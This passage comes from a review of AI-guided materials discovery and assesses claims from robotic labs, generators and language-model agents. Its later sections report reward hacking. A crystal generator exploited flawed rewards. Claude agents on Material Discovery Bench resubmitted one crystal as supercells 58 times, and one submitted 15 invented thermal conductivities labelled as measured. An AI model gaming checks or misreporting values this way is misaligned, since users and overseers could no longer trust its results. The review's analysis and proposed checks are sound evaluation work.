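The corrected A-Lab paper counts a synthesis as successful if it yields either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. By that standard, the A-Lab made 36 of its 57 targets (63%), a good result for 17 days of work on compounds it had no recipes for. Leeman and colleagues assessed whether the lab had discovered any new materials and concluded that it had not, and the correction doesn't dispute this. The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly concludes that the record supports the claim about automated synthesis, while the correction narrows the claim about novelty.

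The explanation that "novel" meant missing from a training set is still hard to reconcile with the original paper. According to a summary line in the PubMed Central copy, the A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds", and few readers would understand "novel" that way.

### MatterGen's stiff oxide

MatterGen, Microsoft's model for generating crystals with chosen properties, had a more direct test. Microsoft used it to generate crystals with a target bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals. The bulk modulus measures resistance to compression, and at 200 gigapascals it takes about 20,000 times atmospheric pressure to shrink a solid's volume by 1%. A team at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology made one of the proposed crystals, an oxide of tantalum and chromium (TaCr<sub>2</sub>O<sub>6</sub>). Microsoft reported in January 2025 that its measured bulk modulus was 169 gigapascals,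 about 15% below the target.

This was a test of inverse design, since researchers chose a target value, generated a structure to match it and measured the result. But a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals is ordinary for a hard oxide. Rutile, the titanium dioxide in white paint, has a bulk modulus of about 210. A generator that produced a dense oxide regardless of the target might well have come as close. A target that few known materials reach would have been more informative, as would ten samples with ten different targets.

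The compound's novelty is also in doubt. Microsoft acknowledged that tantalum and chromium were disordered in the sample, and Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that a chemist made a disordered form of TaCr<sub>2</sub>O<sub>6</sub> in 1971. Mikkel Juelsholt, a materials chemist, argued in 2025 that the compound was in MatterGen's training data. If so, the stiffness measurement is still valid, but it shows that the generator can retrieve a suitable known material, which is much easier than inventing one.

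### ElementsClaw and the rhenium superconductors

The best case so far for a language-model agent is ElementsClaw, built by researchers at Renmin University of China, Alibaba and other Chinese institutions. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes how it combines GPT-5 with Elements, a billion-parameter model of atoms that the team trained on 125 million structures. Versions of Elements predict critical temperatures, estimate stability and generate crystal structures. GPT-5 reads papers and helps decide what to do next, while people prompt it and check its work.

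ElementsClaw first screened about 72,000 known structures and kept 1,524 with a predicted critical temperature above 4 kelvin. It then searched the literature for evidence on each one. After people checked the results, the list contained 158 known superconductors, 385 materials known not to superconduct and 981 with no clear record. A standard database that links superconductors to their crystal structures lacked 66 of the 158. Recovering these 66 from the literature was useful, but they were not new discoveries.

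The agent used the 543 clear cases to train a second model that sorts materials into superconductors and others. The two models then screened 2.4 million crystals and selected 68,000 candidates in 28 hours of computing on a graphics processor. Li and colleagues call these "high-confidence" and say they expand the known superconducting space by orders of magnitude. But the candidates are predictions, and only 29% of the 543 clear cases superconducted, even though all had passed the 4-kelvin threshold. The second model should improve on that rate, but chemists mostly test materials that they already expect to superconduct, so the rate among untested crystals could be lower.

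The laboratory work is much stronger evidence. The abstract announces four superconductors, and the paper describes two more.

| Compound | Where it came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hf<sub>21</sub>Re<sub>25</sub> | An existing crystal database | Superconducts below 2.5 kelvin |
| Zr<sub>4</sub>VRe<sub>7</sub> | An existing list of predicted crystals, but with a new structure from ElementsClaw | 3.5 kelvin |
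| Zr<sub>3</sub>ScRe<sub>8</sub> | The search of 2.4 million crystals, narrowed to relatives of the earlier successes | 6.5 kelvin |
| HfZrRe<sub>4</sub> | Generated | 5.9 kelvin |
| HfZr<sub>3</sub>Re<sub>8</sub> | Generated | 5.9 kelvin |
| Hf<sub>3</sub>ZrRe<sub>8</sub> | Generated | 5.7 kelvin |
| Zr<sub>2</sub>VRe<sub>3</sub> | An existing crystal database | Made, but not a bulk superconductor |
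| HfZrRe | Chosen as a control because ElementsClaw predicted it to be unstable | Separated into several phases |

Zr<sub>4</sub>VRe<sub>7</sub> was on Google DeepMind's GNoME list of predicted crystals. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* reports that two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, criticised the list as a whole because they found little evidence that its candidates are at once new, credible and useful. For Zr<sub>4</sub>VRe<sub>7</sub>, GNoME had the right composition but the wrong structure. ElementsClaw predicted a hexagonal crystal with lower energy, which matched the X-ray pattern.

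ElementsClaw chose Zr<sub>2</sub>VRe<sub>3</sub> for its high predicted critical temperature, but the compound failed when tested. A superconductor expels magnetic fields, so physicists measure what fraction of a sample does this. The fraction was over 70% for Zr<sub>4</sub>VRe<sub>7</sub> but about 0.3% for Zr<sub>2</sub>VRe<sub>3</sub>, a signal so small that a trace of some other phase could explain it. Li and colleagues blame magnetism in the vanadium atoms, which breaks up the electron pairs that carry the supercurrent. They say their DFT training data did not capture this magnetism.

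Even so, all seven compounds that the agent expected to form did form, and six superconducted. This success rate is very high, probably because the agent stayed close to known chemistry. The databases it used already listed HfRe<sub>2</sub> and ZrRe<sub>2</sub> as superconductors, and older measurements put both transition temperatures at roughly 5 to 7 kelvin. HfZrRe<sub>4</sub> has the composition of one unit of HfRe<sub>2</sub> plus one of ZrRe<sub>2</sub>. The other two generated compounds combine HfRe<sub>2</sub> and ZrRe<sub>2</sub> in ratios of 1:3 and 3:1, and all three have transition temperatures in the same range.

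Hafnium and zirconium are chemically very similar and readily replace each other in crystals. If they share positions at random in these samples, the products are, by a strict standard, blends of two known superconductors. Li and colleagues report that the X-ray patterns closely match the predicted structures, but a claim of new compounds would also require showing that a random arrangement fits worse. X-rays can distinguish the two arrangements because hafnium has 72 electrons and zirconium has 40.

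None of the six is useful as it stands. Zr<sub>3</sub>ScRe<sub>8</sub>, the best of them, had a predicted critical temperature above 9 kelvin but a measured one of 6.5 kelvin. The niobium–titanium alloy in MRI magnets superconducts below about 9 kelvin and costs far less than anything made mostly of rhenium, one of the rarest metals. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Hf<sub>21</sub>Re<sub>25</sub> is not a high performer.

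### Two kagome superconductors

The case with the best independent support involves no language model. Physicists used machine learning and DFT to screen a family of compounds in which metal atoms form a kagome lattice, a flat pattern of triangles and hexagons. YRu<sub>3</sub>B<sub>2</sub> was one of the superconductors they predicted. Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2*, made it and its lutetium counterpart, LuRu<sub>3</sub>B<sub>2</sub>. Their magnetic, electrical and heat measurements all showed superconductivity, in close to 100% of the YRu<sub>3</sub>B<sub>2</sub> sample and 90% of the LuRu<sub>3</sub>B<sub>2</sub> sample.

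A separate team, Winiarski, Walczak and colleagues (2025), made YRu<sub>3</sub>B<sub>2</sub> at about the same time. In *YRu3B2*, they found a critical temperature of 0.63 kelvin from its heat capacity, compared with 0.81 kelvin in the other laboratory. The gap is noticeable but unsurprising for two samples made by different routes, and both teams agree that the material superconducts. The claim has therefore reached the stage "reproduced", which few AI-guided predictions do.

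Here too, only the property was new. Winiarski and colleagues compare their crystal's dimensions with values that earlier researchers published, and they note that chemists reported superconductivity in a thorium compound of the same family in 1980. The screens therefore identified a known kind of crystal that was worth testing at lower temperatures.

The predicted critical temperatures were inaccurate. Albu Mustaf and colleagues list predictions of 3.37 kelvin for YRu<sub>3</sub>B<sub>2</sub> and 1.88 kelvin for LuRu<sub>3</sub>B<sub>2</sub>, against measured values of 0.81 and 0.95 kelvin. The first prediction is too high by a factor of about four and the second by a factor of about two. The order is also wrong, so an agent that ranked the two compounds by predicted temperature would have put YRu<sub>3</sub>B<sub>2</sub> first, although its measured temperature is lower.

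Critical temperatures are hard to predict because small errors grow. A common formula, due to the physicist William McMillan, is

*T*<sub>c</sub> = (*Θ* ÷ 1.45) × exp[ −1.04(1 + *λ*) ÷ (*λ* − *μ*(1 + 0.62*λ*)) ]

Here *Θ* is a temperature that reflects how fast the atoms vibrate, *λ* is the strength of the coupling between electrons and vibrations, and *μ* describes the repulsion between electrons, which physicists often set to 0.13. For YRu<sub>3</sub>B<sub>2</sub>, Albu Mustaf and colleagues calculated a *λ* of 0.477 and inferred 0.44 from their measurements. The calculated value is only 8% higher, but using it in the formula raises the critical temperature by about 60%.

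LuRu<sub>3</sub>B<sub>2</sub> also shows that a screen can discard good candidates. The original search dropped it because its calculated vibrations suggested that the crystal might be slightly unstable. The team made it anyway, and it had the higher critical temperature of the two.

### Two magnetic semiconductors that nobody has tested

On 4 October 2026, Vals AI, a company that benchmarks language models, announced two candidate materials for computer memory. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *90+ агентов Claude Opus 5.5 за три дня помогли найти два магнитных* that more than 90 agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found them in three days.

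Vals AI aimed for a semiconductor that sorts electrons by spin, the property that makes each electron a tiny magnet. Ordinary magnets do this too, but their stray fields disturb neighbouring memory cells. Vals AI therefore wanted materials in which two sets of atoms have equal and opposite magnetism, so the crystal has no net field. Because the two sets sit in different surroundings, electrons of opposite spin still have different energies. Vals AI's *Two Room-Temperature Antiferromagnetic Semiconductor Candidates* (2026) describes the target as a wide "spin window", a range of energies bordering the band gap in which electrons of only one spin can exist. For the material to work well at room temperature, the window must be much wider than the energy of thermal motion, about 26 meV.

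The agents designed the first candidate, YBaMnFeO<sub>5</sub>, which has a calculated band gap of 2.35 eV. As far as Vals AI could find, nobody has made it. It works only if its manganese and iron atoms alternate like the squares of a chessboard, and iXBT reports that this order breaks down near 950 kelvin (about 680 °C). Chemists usually make such oxides at 900 to 1300 °C, so the atoms would enter the crystal at random, and after cooling below 680 °C they might move too slowly to shift into the alternating pattern.

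Checking whether the atoms are ordered would also be difficult. Manganese has 25 electrons and iron has 26, so the extra X-ray peaks from ordering would be about as faint as those of iron and cobalt. A robotic laboratory like the A-Lab could make a disordered powder, fit its X-ray pattern closely with the ordered structure and report that it had made the ordered material. Neutrons would show the difference, because manganese and iron scatter them very differently, but only a few large facilities have neutron beams.

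The second candidate, KV[Cr(CN)<sub>6</sub>], is a relative of the pigment Prussian blue, and chemists first made it in 1999. That sample stayed magnetically ordered up to 376 kelvin (103 °C), well above room temperature. By comparison, two compounds of the same magnetic type that physicists predicted in 2025 should lose their order at 210 and 75 kelvin, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Semi-conducteurs magnétiques* (2026). The agents recognised that an old material might have a property that people now want.

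But the 1999 sample was a powder with water in its pores, and its magnetism did not cancel completely, whereas the agents modeled a perfect, dry crystal. When they added water to the model, one of the spin windows shrank by more than half in calculations with a fast version of DFT, but the sorting remained intact with a slower and usually more accurate version. No one has measured the band gap or the spin window of either material.

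Vals AI described all this fairly. It called the materials "candidates" in its title and published the calculations, the code and a list of caveats. The next step for KV[Cr(CN)<sub>6</sub>] is to make a fresh, drier sample and measure how it sorts electrons. This would take little work by the field's standards, because a recipe already exists.

### Why stable candidates often cannot be made

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida ran one of the few broad tests of whether materials from computed databases can be made. They chose 34 three-element compounds that at least one of three large databases listed as on or close to the hull. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and kept some of the samples at 1000 °C for a week. Agents search the same databases, although these candidates did not come from a language model.

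Only eight of the 34 gave a predicted structure or another ordered structure with the same composition. Three of those eight were already in the literature. By the strictest standard, three were new compounds: GdPt<sub>2</sub>Ge, TiPt<sub>5</sub>Si and ZrPt<sub>5</sub>Si. The other 26 failed in several ways:

- Ten formed a disordered version of the predicted crystal. In three of these, the X-ray data could not rule out the ordered one.
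- One formed a different disordered crystal.
- Eleven separated into other phases, mostly known compounds.
- Four gave patterns that the team could not identify.

The stability calculations were often unreliable. Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. For Ti<sub>2</sub>Pt<sub>8</sub>Ge and Ti<sub>2</sub>Pt<sub>8</sub>Si, two databases disagreed by about 100 meV per atom. A compound can also wrongly look stable when a competing compound is missing or its energy is badly calculated. The A-Lab tried repeatedly to make La<sub>5</sub>Mn<sub>5</sub>O<sub>16</sub> and always got LaMnO<sub>3</sub>, a well-known compound that DFT wrongly places 120 meV per atom above the hull. With a realistic energy for LaMnO<sub>3</sub>, the target would not have looked stable.

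A structure on the hull can still be unstable if its atoms shift slightly. The forces on the atoms are zero at the calculated positions, but some small shifts lower the energy, as with a ball balanced on a ridge. Di Gianluca and colleagues checked for this instability with an interatomic potential. For eight of their targets, every structure below the hull was unstable in this way, and none of the eight formed. The test is imperfect, as LuRu<sub>3</sub>B<sub>2</sub> shows.

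Some compounds are probably stable but hard to make. Szymanski and colleagues attribute 11 of the A-Lab's 17 failures to slow reactions and only three to errors in the calculations. In one other failure, an ingredient evaporated before it could react, and in another, the product melted and set as a glass. They saw no clear link between a target's calculated stability and whether the robots could make it, but nearly all the targets were so close to the hull that a link would have been hard to see.

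A larger margin of stability seems to help. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Gautier and colleagues made 15 of the 16 new compounds they attempted. Gautier's group kept to one well-understood chemical family, and their six purest products were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull of competing phases. That is about five times the typical margin among the Florida successes and larger than the usual errors of DFT. Another group tried 15 sulfides and selenides in less familiar systems and made none of them. An agent told to find surprising materials will tend to work in less familiar systems too.

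### What unpublished failures do to synthesizability models

Developers have tried to train models to predict whether a candidate material can be made. Databases of known crystals provide many examples of success, but failures are rarely published. Developers therefore usually use computed structures that nobody has reported making as examples of failure, although some of these would be easy to make.

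One standard correction works as follows. Train a model to estimate *g*, the probability that a given compound is in the database of known crystals. Let *c* be the share of all makeable compounds that chemists have already made. Then

probability that the compound can be made = *g* ÷ *c*

If *g* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.25, the probability is 80%. If *c* is 0.5, it is 40%. Nobody knows *c*, and it can't be worked out from a list of successes. Chemists also prefer affordable elements, familiar families of materials and materials with an obvious use, but the formula assumes they have made a random sample of what can be made. A model trained on their choices partly learns these preferences.

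The lack of reported failures also makes such models hard to test. A developer can check how many known compounds the model accepts, but a model that accepts everything would score 100%. To count false positives, someone has to try to make compounds that the model accepts and report the ones that don't form.

In the Florida study, Di Gianluca and colleagues used an existing model that estimates from the formula alone whether a compound will be disordered. Eleven of their 34 targets had a predicted probability of disorder below 20%, lay below the hull in one database and passed the vibration test. Eight of these 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. The eight successes alone could not have shown that these three criteria screen out targets that don't form.

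An agent could apply this filter today without new DFT calculations. The filter still needs testing on new compounds, because Di Gianluca and colleagues set the criteria after seeing which samples had formed. Even if they had set them beforehand, eight out of 11 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 94%.

A report of a failed synthesis is useful only if it includes the recipe. About 70% of the 353 recipes the A-Lab tried did not produce their target, even though most of the targets could be made. Two compounds it failed to make, Y<sub>3</sub>Ga<sub>3</sub>In<sub>2</sub>O<sub>12</sub> and Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>, formed after people reground the powder by hand and heated it to a higher temperature.

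## Do agents claim more than they have found?

Agents sometimes claim more than they have found, even when their numbers are correct. A program can calculate a candidate material's energy correctly and still count the material as a discovery when no chemist would call it new. In one 2026 study, a crystal generator filled its list of new materials with familiar metals in unfamiliar arrangements. In a benchmark published the same year, a language-model agent submitted one crystal 58 times and made up thermal conductivities for others.

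### Why a search finds the mistakes in a score

Researchers can't test every proposed structure in the lab, so a search optimises a *proxy*, a quantity that is easier to compute and usually tracks the property they want. For example, energy above the hull is a proxy for whether a compound will form. Even a proxy that is accurate for almost every candidate can ruin a search, because the search may select the few candidates it gets wrong.

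Suppose a surrogate estimates the energy above the hull of 10,000 candidates whose true values lie between 0 and 400 meV per atom. For 9,900 of them it is off by 20 meV. The other 100 contain an unfamiliar combination of elements, and for these its estimates are 500 meV too low. The average error is

0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 500 ≈ 25 meV per atom

which is barely worse than 20 and would look fine in a benchmark. But the surrogate places the faulty 100 between 100 and 500 meV below the hull, and places no other candidate more than 20 meV below it. A researcher who picks the best 100 gets all of the faulty ones and nothing else.

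*Online Surrogate Repair* (Feng, Torr and Andreis, 2026) describes the same effect. A search that maximises a surrogate's predictions favours regions that the surrogate overestimates, so one local error can determine where the search goes even if the average error is low.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it trains the generator to produce more of whatever scored well, even if the program has no notion of cheating. If 1% of its output falls in the faulty region and each round of training doubles the odds of landing there, such structures make up more than half of the output after seven rounds.

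### Five rewards and five exploits

Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, kept an unusually complete record of such failures while training their crystal generator. The generator starts with atoms of no assigned element, moves them into place and gives each one an element. Earlier reinforcement learning on similar generators either did not train the choice of elements or steered it indirectly. Prakash and colleagues changed the probability of each choice directly, which gave the training more influence over the chemistry but also more ways to raise the score without improving the materials.

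| What the reward measured | What the generator came to produce | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|
| How little the atoms moved during relaxation | Structures that barely moved but had implausible energies | Rewarded low energy instead |
| Formation energy | Strongly bound fluorides far above the hull | Rewarded low energy above the hull |
| Energy above the hull, with no lower limit | Lithium–oxygen structures that the interatomic potential wrongly placed far below the hull | Gave no extra credit for being below the hull |
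| The same with a lower limit, plus a term for geometry | Oxygen–fluorine structures with few known competitors | Ignored structures with fewer than 12 reference phases near the hull |
| Stability, novelty and variety | Single elements in new packings | Penalised every single-element structure |

The formation-energy reward failed because a strongly bound compound can still be unstable. After 350 rounds, the median formation energy had fallen to a favorable −2.31 eV per atom, but the median structure was 1.08 eV per atom above the convex hull. The share of structures containing fluorine had risen from 14% to 91%.

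A common remedy for this kind of drift is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Prakash and colleagues tried this against the oxygen–fluorine structures, but it didn't help, and the share of structures with fluorine still rose from 12% to 60%. When they ignored structures with few reference phases, the share fell from 12% to 7%.

But that guard created the next exploit. Structures that the training ignored received no reward or penalty, and the generator drifted toward them. Most were single elements. Magnesium atoms, for example, normally stack in a hexagonal pattern, but the generator produced a cubic stacking, which has only slightly higher energy. Few other arrangements of pure magnesium are on record to compare its energy with, and no entry in the reference set matched it, so the benchmark counted it as a nearly stable new material.

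The final reward, with all the guards in place, is

reward = −1 + *c* × (stability + creativity + 1) + 0.4 × coverage

- Stability is 0 for a structure on or below the hull and falls in proportion to its distance above, reaching −1 at 1 eV per atom.
- Creativity is 1 if the structure matches nothing in the training set and no earlier structure in the batch. It is 0 if it fails both tests, with partial credit in between.
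- *c* is 1 if a composition appears up to three times in a group of 16 structures, and falls to 0 if it appears six times.
- Coverage runs from 0 to 1 and favours compositions that keep the batch as varied as the training set.

A new structure 0.05 eV above the hull, with a coverage of 0.5 and no repeats, scores −1 + (−0.05 + 1 + 1) + 0.2 = 1.15. If its composition appears six times in the group, it scores −0.8. Single-element structures get a stability of −1 whatever their energy, so a new packing of magnesium with the same coverage scores 0.2. Structures more than 0.1 eV below the hull also get a stability of −1, because a value that low almost certainly comes from an error in the potential.

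### What the 45.5% contains

Prakash and colleagues tested the results with LeMat-GenBench, a public benchmark for crystal generators. The benchmark evaluates 2,500 structures from each generator. A structure passes if it is distinct from the others, absent from a database of about 5.3 million structures, and within 0.1 eV per atom of the convex hull when calculated with at least two of three interatomic potentials.

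| Generator | Structures that passed | Single elements among them | Compounds among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 336 (13.4%) | 7 | 329 |
| Trained without the single-element guard | 939 (37.6%) | 502 | 437 |
| Trained with all the guards | 1,138 (45.5%) | 4 | 1,134 |

Without the guard, the pass rate nearly tripled but the number of compounds rose by only a third, a difference not visible from the pass rate alone. Other evaluation code would not have helped much either. Prakash and colleagues ran 20 of the single-element packings through the software released with Microsoft's MatterGen, and it accepted 16 as stable, unique and new.

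The guarded result is a real improvement as the benchmark measures it. Picking the best 2,500 of nearly 48,000 structures from the untrained generator gave a pass rate of only 7.7%, mostly because the most stable structures were already known. Some of the gain could come from overlap between the reward and the benchmark, since both depend on novelty and uniqueness, but a version trained without the creativity term still reached 39.3%.

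Of the passing structures, 23.5% have fewer than 12 reference phases near their hulls, and Prakash and colleagues treat these as candidates only. Without such structures in either count, the pass rate still rose more than threefold, from about 10.5% to 35%.

Training did not increase the number of new, distinct structures on or below the hull, which was eight before and seven afterwards. The reward probably explains this, because moving a structure from 0.1 eV above the hull onto it adds only 0.1 to its score, while being new and unique adds ten times as much. The share of structures that passed the benchmark's basic structural checks also fell, from 94.1% to 69.8%. The generator became much better at making structures that are nearly stable by calculation, but many such structures don't form in a furnace, as the Florida experiments showed.

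Prakash and colleagues then checked a sample with DFT, which had played no part in the reward. For 63 of the 67 structures with enough reference phases, DFT and the potential gave the same result on whether the structure was within 0.1 eV of the hull. The energies from the two methods differed by 16 meV per atom on average. In the worst of the four disagreements, Mg<sub>2</sub>Yb<sub>4</sub> was slightly below the hull according to the potential and 155 meV above it according to DFT. The 67 structures came from several versions of the generator. For the final version alone, the two methods matched on 20 of 22 structures, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 71% to 99%.

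The check shows that the generator was not mainly exploiting errors in the potential. It can't rule out errors that DFT shares, and it doesn't test whether the structures are interesting. Six of the 22 contain only rare-earth metals, such as LuSmY<sub>3</sub> and HoNdPrTb<sub>5</sub>. These metals are so similar that they often mix at random, and a furnace would probably produce an ordinary alloy instead of the ordered crystal. Mixing them also changes the energy very little, so almost any arrangement is near the hull, and few of the exact arrangements are in a database.

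This may be a milder version of the magnesium exploit, with several elements instead of one. The team chose the sample partly by number of elements, so we can't use six in 22 to estimate how common such structures are. But the average formation energy of the generator's valid output also rose from −0.73 to −0.06 eV per atom, which suggests a broad shift toward weakly bound mixtures of metals.

The reward may be better than this suggests. When Prakash and colleagues used it to train Park and Walsh's generator, which controls the elements less directly, the pass rate rose from 36.6% to 43.7%, and the number of new structures on or below the hull rose from 36 to 52. Each figure comes from a single training run.

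### Material Discovery Bench

The generator contains no language model. Material Discovery Bench, which Discovered Materials published in August 2026, tests language-model agents on the heat-conducting dielectric. Each agent works through 30 to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per run and submits candidates with recipes for making them. A candidate counts if calculations show that it has

- a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin, about 14 times that of silica glass
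- a permittivity below 10
- a Young's modulus, or resistance to stretching, of at least 20 gigapascals
- a shear modulus, or resistance to twisting out of shape, of at least 6 gigapascals.

It must also be dynamically stable, meaning that no small shift of its atoms lowers its energy.

These thresholds are fairly loose. Diamond passes all of them easily, and a permittivity of 9 would pass although it is more than twice silica's. The hard part is finding a new material that passes. The listed criteria also set no limit on the energy above the hull, so most of the evidence that anyone could make the material has to come from the recipe.

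| Model | Successful candidates per run | Recipes graded critically flawed | Recipes graded plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 81% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 96% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | – | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 88% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | – | 0 |

All seven models found candidates that passed the calculations, and Discovered Materials has released more than 500. Only one candidate came with a plausible recipe. Reviewers graded a recipe "critically flawed" if they would not attempt it, usually because it had no reasonable route to the intended crystal. Some recipes would have been dangerous. Most of the rest were good enough to try but unlikely to work.

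The gap between candidates and recipes is not very surprising. An agent can change a structure and recalculate a property many times in one run, but it cannot test a recipe. Published recipes are also least useful for crystals unlike any that chemists have made.

The heading "Materials Discovered" on the company's leaderboard therefore overstates the results, even with the word "computational" beside it. All of the materials are at the "computed" stage of evidence described in the first section. To the company's credit, it put the number of plausible recipes in the next column, where readers can see how small it is.

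The benchmark has several weaknesses. Discovered Materials sells the kind of work the benchmark measures, and it announced the benchmark together with a $9 million funding round, according to Business Standard's *AI materials startup Discovered Materials raises $9 million seed round*. The leaderboard gives neither the number of runs nor an error range, so it is unclear whether 4.0 candidates per run is meaningfully better than 3.4. The verdicts for two models also add up to slightly more than their stated totals (163 against 160 for Fable 5, and 224 against 222 for Opus 5).

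A language model graded the recipes using criteria written by thin-film specialists. The specialists also reviewed and calibrated its grading, but the company's summary gives no rate of agreement between them and the model. If the model is too strict, some of the rejected recipes would work, and trying a sample of them would help check this. Discovered Materials says an experiment often costs hundreds of dollars. At $300 each, trying 50 rejected recipes would cost about $15,000, before labour and equipment. That seems a good use of money for a company that wants people to trust its grader.

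The calculated thermal conductivities are also proxies. Researchers have often compared interatomic potentials by how well they predict energies, but Columbia Engineering reports that models that do this well have tended to distort the small atomic vibrations that carry heat in an insulator. Even a correct value for a perfect crystal would probably be too high for a thin film full of grain boundaries.

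Discovered Materials seems well aware of this. It later offered $1 million in prizes for five open problems in materials science. Clubic's *Une start-up promet un million de dollars pour résoudre cinq problèmes scientifiques* lists the problems, which include a better version of DFT and a method for predicting thermal properties from grain structure. Fernholz's *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* reports that the company first let leading models work on each problem for several days, and they made little progress. Those attempts suggest that agents won't soon remove the errors in their own tools, though they don't show that the models overclaimed.

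Business Standard also quotes co-founder Akash Ramdas as saying that in three months the company made new thermal materials that match products the largest chemical companies took years to develop. The article gives no names or measurements. The company may well have made something good that was not in the benchmark, but without data, Ramdas's claim is no better supported than the agents' claims.

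### One crystal, 58 submissions

Discovered Materials also reports several kinds of reward hacking, mostly by Anthropic's Claude models. It reports less by OpenAI's models, which tended instead to become confused during long runs.

In one early run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times. A crystal can be described by its smallest repeating block or by a supercell, a larger block made of several copies of the smallest one. The novelty check compared only the blocks, so it treated each larger one as a new material. Claude Opus 5 did the same 10 times in one run. Even if every property submitted for these copies were correct, the count of discoveries would be too high.

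In another run, Fable 5 worked through a series of diamanes, which are extremely thin layers of diamond with hydrogen on their surfaces. Adding carbon layers changes the formula from C<sub>2</sub>H to C<sub>3</sub>H, C<sub>4</sub>H and so on, and each formula counts as a new composition. The model wrote in its notes that "each distinct composition adds a ~0.74-scoring candidate with a proven recipe template". Thicker diamanes are more like ordinary diamond, and the permittivity in the model's table rises from 4.47 for C<sub>2</sub>H to 5.14 for C<sub>5</sub>H, toward diamond's 5.7.

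During this run, the agent made 15 submissions in a row with thermal conductivities it had invented. Its instructions asked for "measured" values only, meaning values that a tool had calculated. Its table lists 684 watts per metre-kelvin for C<sub>2</sub>H and 658 for C<sub>4</sub>H, both marked as measured, and between them 660 for C<sub>3</sub>H, marked "never measured".

That guess is sensible and may be close, but a user who saw only the submission could not tell it from a calculation. The agent had distinguished the two in its own notes, so it had the information needed for an honest report when it submitted the number.

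Discovered Materials says that Fable 5 "lies and cheats". The invented values fit that description better than the repeated crystals do. An agent told to find as many distinct structures as possible might submit supercells without trying to deceive anyone if its checker accepts them. The effect on the results is the same whether or not the agent meant to deceive, and the company noticed only because somebody checked more than the score.

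### Which checks would have caught these errors

The simplest fix for the repeated crystal is to reduce every submission to its smallest repeating block before comparing them. This wouldn't catch the diamanes, which really are different structures. Somebody has to decide whether a series of almost identical materials counts as one discovery or several, and the benchmark's score will depend on that choice.

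Crystalyse requires each reported property to trace back to a tool call, to prevent invented numbers. This rule would have caught the 15 conductivities if the software blocked the submission instead of only logging the problem. It would have accepted the cubic magnesium and all 58 copies of the crystal, because tools had produced their numbers.

The Discovered Materials grader recomputes thermal properties for every submission, which keeps invented values out of the final score. The agent knew the grader would do this and guessed anyway. Guessing may have been a reasonable way to save time, since a wrong guess doesn't lower the score if the grader replaces it. A better grader would also compare the submitted value with its own and deduct points for a large difference. Where possible, it would calculate its value with a different method from the agent's.

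To establish that a material is new, an agent has to show that nobody has reported it. Tracing and recomputing can't show this, and a search that finds nothing is weak evidence. For example, Vals AI's agents picked out KV[Cr(CN)<sub>6</sub>], a 1999 compound, but according to *90+ агентов Claude Opus 5.5 за три дня помогли найти два магнитных*, a 2008 paper had already recorded that its electrons separate in energy by spin. That paper was about magnetic coupling under pressure and didn't pursue the point. Only the proposal to use the compound as a semiconductor for memory remains new, and that is a smaller claim than finding the effect.

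*The Reliability Gap in Agentic Evidence Verification for Materials Science* describes a test of this skill. Agents extract several properties from each of 200 papers in a superconductor database and search the live web for precedents. In some cases, the right answer is that no precedent exists. Any agent that calls its candidates new should have to pass a test of this kind.

### Repairing the surrogate during the search

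Tracing and recomputing check candidates after the agent has found them, whereas Feng and colleagues try to correct the surrogate during the search. Their agent gets quick feedback from the surrogate after every attempt, and the program archives every design the agent proposes. At regular intervals, a separate rule picks one archived design for a slower, more accurate evaluation. The program adds the result to the surrogate's data, so it informs all later feedback.

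The choice of design matters a great deal. One obvious rule is to test wherever the surrogate is least certain, which should improve its predictions overall. Feng and colleagues found that a rule called expected improvement works much better:

expected improvement = average of max(predicted value − best measured value, 0)

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a design would beat the best result so far, taken over the surrogate's predicted values and counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best conductivity so far is 52. The surrogate predicts exactly 50 for design A, and gives design B equal chances of 30 and 60. A's expected improvement is 0, because 50 is below 52. B's is ½ × 8 = 4, although its average prediction is only 45. If the surrogate wrongly predicts 80 for some design, that design's expected improvement is 28, so the rule selects it for testing early and the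 result corrects the error.

Feng and colleagues compared the rules on 40 artificial problems, using 32 accurate evaluations each. They measured *regret*, the gap between the best design and the one the surrogate would choose, as a fraction of the typical range of values. Expected improvement cut regret by 0.41 on average. Testing the least certain designs cut it by 0.06 and random testing by 0.05, but both improved the surrogate's average accuracy more than expected improvement did. A developer who judges a surrogate by its average error could therefore choose the wrong way to repair it.

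Feng and colleagues then ran a full search of 200 attempts on 20 other artificial problems. Without repair, the final regret was 0.143. Doing all 32 evaluations before the search reduced it to 0.098, and spreading them through the search reduced it to 0.055. Accurate evaluations at all 200 attempts, with the same rule choosing the designs, gave 0.028. When they added random errors to the measurements, the regret with 32 evaluations rose to 0.091, still well below the 0.155 without repair.

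On a benchmark for materials discovery, the method needed 84% to 90% fewer high-accuracy calculations to find the same number of materials. Repairing the surrogate this way makes it agree with those calculations near the best candidates, not with experiments, so any errors in the calculations remain. It also can't correct a badly chosen goal, since a perfectly repaired surrogate would have found single-element packings faster if the goal had allowed them.

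In principle, an experiment could replace the compute-intensive calculation. The agent would then learn from real samples, but a failed synthesis gives no conductivity measurement. The program would have to record the failure without treating the material as a poor conductor.

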